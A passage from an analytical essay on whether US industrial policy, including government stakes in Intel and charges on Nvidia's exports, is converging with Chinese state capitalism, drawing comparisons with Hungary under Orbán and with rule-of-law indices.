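Some of the deals look more Russian than Chinese. Shagina (2025), in *America's Quiet Turn Towards State Capitalism*, identifies two models. The MP Materials deal follows the Chinese model, in which the state builds up a company it considers strategic. Nvidia's export payments follow the Russian model, in which profitable companies share their income with the state in return for access or protection. In September 2025, she thought the Russian model was dominant and warned that such payments are never a one-off. Three months later, the government raised its price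 for Nvidia's exports, though the new price was for a better chip.

Other scholars doubt that the United States is imitating any one country. Alami sees governments on every continent taking a larger economic role. One country's subsidies or tariffs provoke its rivals to respond with their own. This rivalry explains why Washington is intervening more, but not why it now bargains with one company at a time. The Biden administration faced the same rivalry with China but published criteria for its grants.

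Wang Lei, a researcher at a Beijing institute, thinks the United States is moving closer to an East Asian model that includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as China (*How America's Economic Model Is Evolving*, 2025). The grouping is broad, but it is a useful reminder that an interventionist state need not become like China's. Japan steered its industries for decades after the Second World War while holding competitive elections.

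### The defence

Officials defend the policy mainly as a response to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2025 that a country facing a non-market economy like China's has to use industrial policy. A year and a half earlier, Ip (2024) had argued in *America Is Sliding Toward Chinese-Style Capitalism* that China had tilted international competition so far in its own favour that other countries had to adopt state capitalism too.

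That is a good reason to respond, but copying China may not work. In his 2025 column, Ip cites the economist Barry Naughton, who found that China's rapid growth since 1979 came from markets, not the state. Growth has slowed as Xi Jinping has reasserted control, though it would probably have slowed anyway as China grew richer. The leading Chinese AI developers also owe much of their success to talent and competition, so copying the state shareholdings might not reproduce that success.

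LPE Project's *intel and the new state capitalism* also defends public ownership, but from the left, arguing that markets cannot be relied on for national security, regional development or good labour standards. It criticises the Intel deal because the government spent $8.9 billion to pursue these goals but signed away the means to direct the money towards them. Lincicome objects that the deal gives the government too much influence. Both have a point, because the contract gives officials little power over Intel, but they have a great deal of informal power over Intel's customers.

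Some Democrats would like to keep the tools and use them better. Jared Bernstein, who chaired Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, agrees with Ip's diagnosis in *U.S. Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* but asks whether there is something useful in the approach. The New Republic's *Don't Let Trump Define What State Capitalism Can Be* argues that a second Biden administration, or a Harris one, would probably have become more interventionist anyway, partly because tight budgets made another round of tax credits less likely. It also says Democrats would have had to choose between America's tradition of lawsuits and the methods of rapidly developing countries, such as informal guidance and close relationships with companies. Those relationships might get factories built sooner, but they also make it possible for officials to do companies favours in secret.

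### Seven comparisons

A single verdict on convergence would hide large differences between one part of the relationship and another.

| | United States | China | Are they getting closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Announced stakes worth $30.3 billion, less than 0.1% of the value of the stock market | State firms produce roughly 20 to 28% of output, depending on the estimate | Barely |
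| Discretion over single firms | Trump and Nvidia's chief executive haggled over a charge for exports | Regulators halted Ant's share sale ten days after Jack Ma's speech | Yes, considerably |
| Control of management | Officials vetoed the end of production at a U.S. Steel plant | Party committees in state firms discuss major decisions before the board does | Somewhat |
| Courts | Anthropic overturned a government-wide ban, but not its Pentagon designation | Alibaba accepted a $2.8 billion fine without suing | A little |
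| Elections and press | The opposition won both houses of Congress in 2026, and newspapers examined the president's share trades | One party has ruled since 1949, and its censors control the news | A little, for the press |
| Freedom to leave | Founders can move abroad, but American export controls can still reach them | Beijing blocked the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore | A little |
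| Who directs whom | Officials pressured Intel, while technology executives influenced AI policy | National leaders discipline owners, while local officials trade favours with them | Unclear |

The US government owns far less of its country's industry than the Chinese government does, but the gap could narrow quickly. Nvidia is worth more than $5 trillion, so the 10 percent stake that Trump has considered would be worth over sixteen times as much as all the stakes the US government has announced combined.

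The two countries have become most alike in how officials treat individual firms. In China, thousands of local officials can decide whether a business succeeds or fails, as the seven vice-mayors with their lists of favoured firms did. In the United States, the recent bargaining has mostly involved the president and a few cabinet members. American policy is more erratic as a result, because it depends on one person's preferences, but a single election could also change it a great deal.

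American limits on leaving the country are much looser than Chinese ones. The US government has not taken the passports of OpenAI's researchers. But a company that moves abroad is still subject to American power if it needs American technology. In August and September 2025, for example, the government withdrew permissions that Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC had relied on to supply their factories in China, as Shagina describes.

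Milanovic's political capitalism requires a state that can overrule the rich. Whether the American state directs the rich or follows them is the hardest part of the comparison to judge, and the evidence is mixed. Stiglitz sees the influence of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk in a 2026 executive order on AI, which rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. Yet at about the same time, the administration banned Anthropic's exports and asked OpenAI to delay a release.

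SpaceX also complicates the comparison with China. When Trump fell out with Musk in June 2025, he threatened to cancel the company's government contracts, but the government needed its rockets and kept buying them. Beijing could replace a payments company like Ant much more easily than Washington could replace SpaceX. The American state is less autonomous than the Chinese state Milanovic describes, because it can bully Intel but not SpaceX.

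### Rule-of-law indices

Several organisations try to measure how well laws bind governments. The World Justice Project ranked the United States 27th of 143 countries in its 2025 index, and 36th for constraints on government powers. Van der Klok reports in *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds* that the American score fell that year. China has ranked in the 90s in recent editions, and close to the bottom for constraints on government.

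Other organisations also report a decline in American democracy. International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026) says that nearly half of its 30 indicators for the country, including judicial independence and press freedom, are at their lowest since its records began in 1975. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) assessed eight areas from July to October 2026 and rated one stable, five under pressure and two a serious concern.

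Even when the United States scores at a record low, it can still rank above most countries. In 2025, Reporters Without Borders ranked it 57th of 180 countries for press freedom and China 178th. Other countries are declining too. About 68 percent scored lower in the World Justice Project's 2025 index, as Marica (2025) reports in *Romania ranks lower in this year’s WJP Rule of Law Index*, and the Atlantic Council's *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2026) finds that the rule of law has weakened worldwide since 2020. This fits Alami's idea of a worldwide change better than the idea that Washington is copying Beijing.

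These indices are a crude test of the convergence claim because an overall rank combines many things that have little to do with how officials treat companies. For example, the United States ranked 112th for the accessibility and affordability of its civil courts, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025). That is a serious problem for a tenant facing eviction, but much less of one for a company like Nvidia, which can afford lawyers.

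Rankings also depend on how researchers combine the data. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) recalculated its 2021 index for businesses, the new method alone improved Argentina's position by about 26 percentage points. The World Justice Project surveys experts and households, so its scores partly reflect opinion, including the experts' opinion of the president. Together, the indices are decent evidence that American institutions have weakened but remain far stronger than China's. They don't measure how many companies now need connections in the White House.

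### Is Hungary a closer comparison?

Hungary ranked 79th in the World Justice Project's 2025 index, not far above China, even though Hungarians could vote their government out. They did so in April 2026, after Viktor Orbán had been prime minister for sixteen years. In that time Hungary kept private ownership and contested elections, but Orbán's party, Fidesz, gained a lot of influence over courts, news media and business.

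*Growth by Intervention* (Bartha 2026) examines the construction firms among Hungary's 1,000 largest companies. It counts a firm as politically connected if an owner or senior manager has held public office or has documented close ties to officeholders. It identifies 29 such firms, and about two-thirds of them trace back to four people.

None of the ten largest construction firms in 2008 belonged to the connected group, but six did by 2024. Over the same period, the connected firms' share of the sample's profits rose from 16 percent to 56 percent. In 2024 they exported almost nothing and earned a return on equity of 41.8 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the others.

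The whole industry's output, adjusted for inflation, rose about 62 percent from 2010 to 2024, but its output per hour of work was no higher in 2024 than in 2000. Romania's construction output grew about as fast after 2010, and its productivity rose by roughly half. The connected Hungarian firms also put much of their money into other companies instead of equipment. Buildings, machines and other physical assets fell from 55 percent of these firms' fixed assets in 2010 to 26 percent in 2024.

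Bartha cautions that these patterns do not prove that favouritism caused the industry's poor productivity. Construction productivity has been weak in many rich countries. The connected firms were already more profitable than the others in 2008, two years before Orbán took office. One of the lists Bartha used to identify connected owners also came from a survey of Hungary's richest business people. Firms that had done well were therefore more likely to count as connected, which exaggerates the group's rise.

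These problems are unlikely to explain the whole shift. Bartha cites separate research finding that the share of public procurement, by value, won by firms linked to the governing circle rose from about 1 percent to roughly 18 percent over the decade.

The United States is closer to Hungary than to China in the ways that matter most for the convergence claim. Orbán's government did not need to own favoured firms or put party cells in them. It could help their private owners through public contracts while opposition parties still competed and courts still operated. An American president could do much the same with defence contracts, mineral price floors and loans, without first abolishing any institutions.

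The comparison with Hungary works less well for AI developers. The Hungarian government was by far the biggest customer for large construction projects, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from private customers, many of them abroad. Those customers can also switch to models downloaded from China, a kind of competition that road builders do not face. The two companies would become more like Hungarian builders if their main constraint became access to government contracts or government-controlled electricity.

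Orbán also had far more power than any American president. He won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution and change the electoral system. Trump lost both houses of Congress less than two years into his second term.

The departure of the connected firms' patrons from office in Hungary will help test Bartha's explanation. If political favour made these firms profitable, their profits and market share should now shrink. If the firms keep both, they may have been better businesses than the study suggests, or may have grown too large for anyone to challenge.

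### Can the change be undone?

Democrats won at least 258 House seats in November 2026, their best result since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They also won the Senate. Such elections are the clearest difference from China, where nobody can vote out the officials who ordered the campaign against Alibaba.

The new Congress can investigate the deals much more easily than it can reverse them. Robert Garcia, due to chair the House Oversight Committee, has promised to investigate the Trump family's businesses and cryptocurrency deals, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Lawyer up’*. Elizabeth Warren, in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, has already written to Howard Lutnick to question the Intel investment. But a law ordering the government to sell its shares would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote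 in both houses to override his veto. An override would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted, so Democrats would need more than 30 Republicans to join them. They have a better chance of limiting new purchases, because they can refuse to fund them.

Trump has said he is willing to work with Democrats, according to International Business Times' *After Republicans Lose Both Chambers, Trump Says He's Ready to Work* (2026). A larger public stake in industry is one of the few things he and Bernie Sanders might agree on.

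Neither party has settled on what to do with the portfolio. Trump wants to add to it, and told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the government should take stakes in companies "when people need something". Bessent has warned against buying into Nvidia, and the Republican senator Rand Paul called the Intel purchase a step towards socialism. On the left, Warren has questioned the largest stake, but Sanders wants the government to own half of every large AI company. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might therefore keep the shares and use them for different purposes.

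Free-market economists have been warning Republicans that their opponents could one day use the same powers over companies. In the Washington Examiner's *State your business*, Johan Norberg of the Cato Institute says the party should ask what happens when its worst enemies are in charge. Ryan Young of the Competitive Enterprise Institute imagines a Democratic administration declaring a climate emergency and using those powers to address it.

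Shareholders may force a sale sooner, because the lawsuit over Intel asks the court to unwind the government's stake. If the judge rules that the CHIPS Act did not authorise the stake, other stakes under the same law would also be in doubt, according to *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026). The Commerce Department says the deal was lawful and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

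Part of the change will be harder to reverse because it began before Trump's second term. Ip argued in a 2024 column, while Biden was president, that the two countries were converging. Trump's best-known deals also relied on Biden's actions. The Intel shares came from CHIPS Act grants, the charge on Nvidia's exports depended on chip controls that Biden had introduced and tightened, and Trump could demand a golden share in U.S. Steel partly because Biden had blocked its sale. Ryan Bourne, another Cato economist, makes the connection in the title of *Industrial Policy was the Gateway Drug to Cronyism*.

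Subsidies and export controls did not have to lead to government demands for shares or a cut of sales, so the title goes too far if it means that they did. Biden used both without making such demands, and a future president could return to published criteria while keeping them. But Congress gave officials broad powers and relied largely on their restraint, so electing a more restrained president would still leave those powers in place for the one after.

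The government has sold large stakes before, including its stake in General Motors, but it would be harder to persuade companies and investors that political favour no longer matters. In February 2026 Lincicome quoted an executive at the investment bank Jefferies as saying that analysts would have to consider a company's "political relationship with the state". Even if the government sells all its shares, investors will have reason to keep considering that relationship as long as they expect some future president to bargain the way Trump has.
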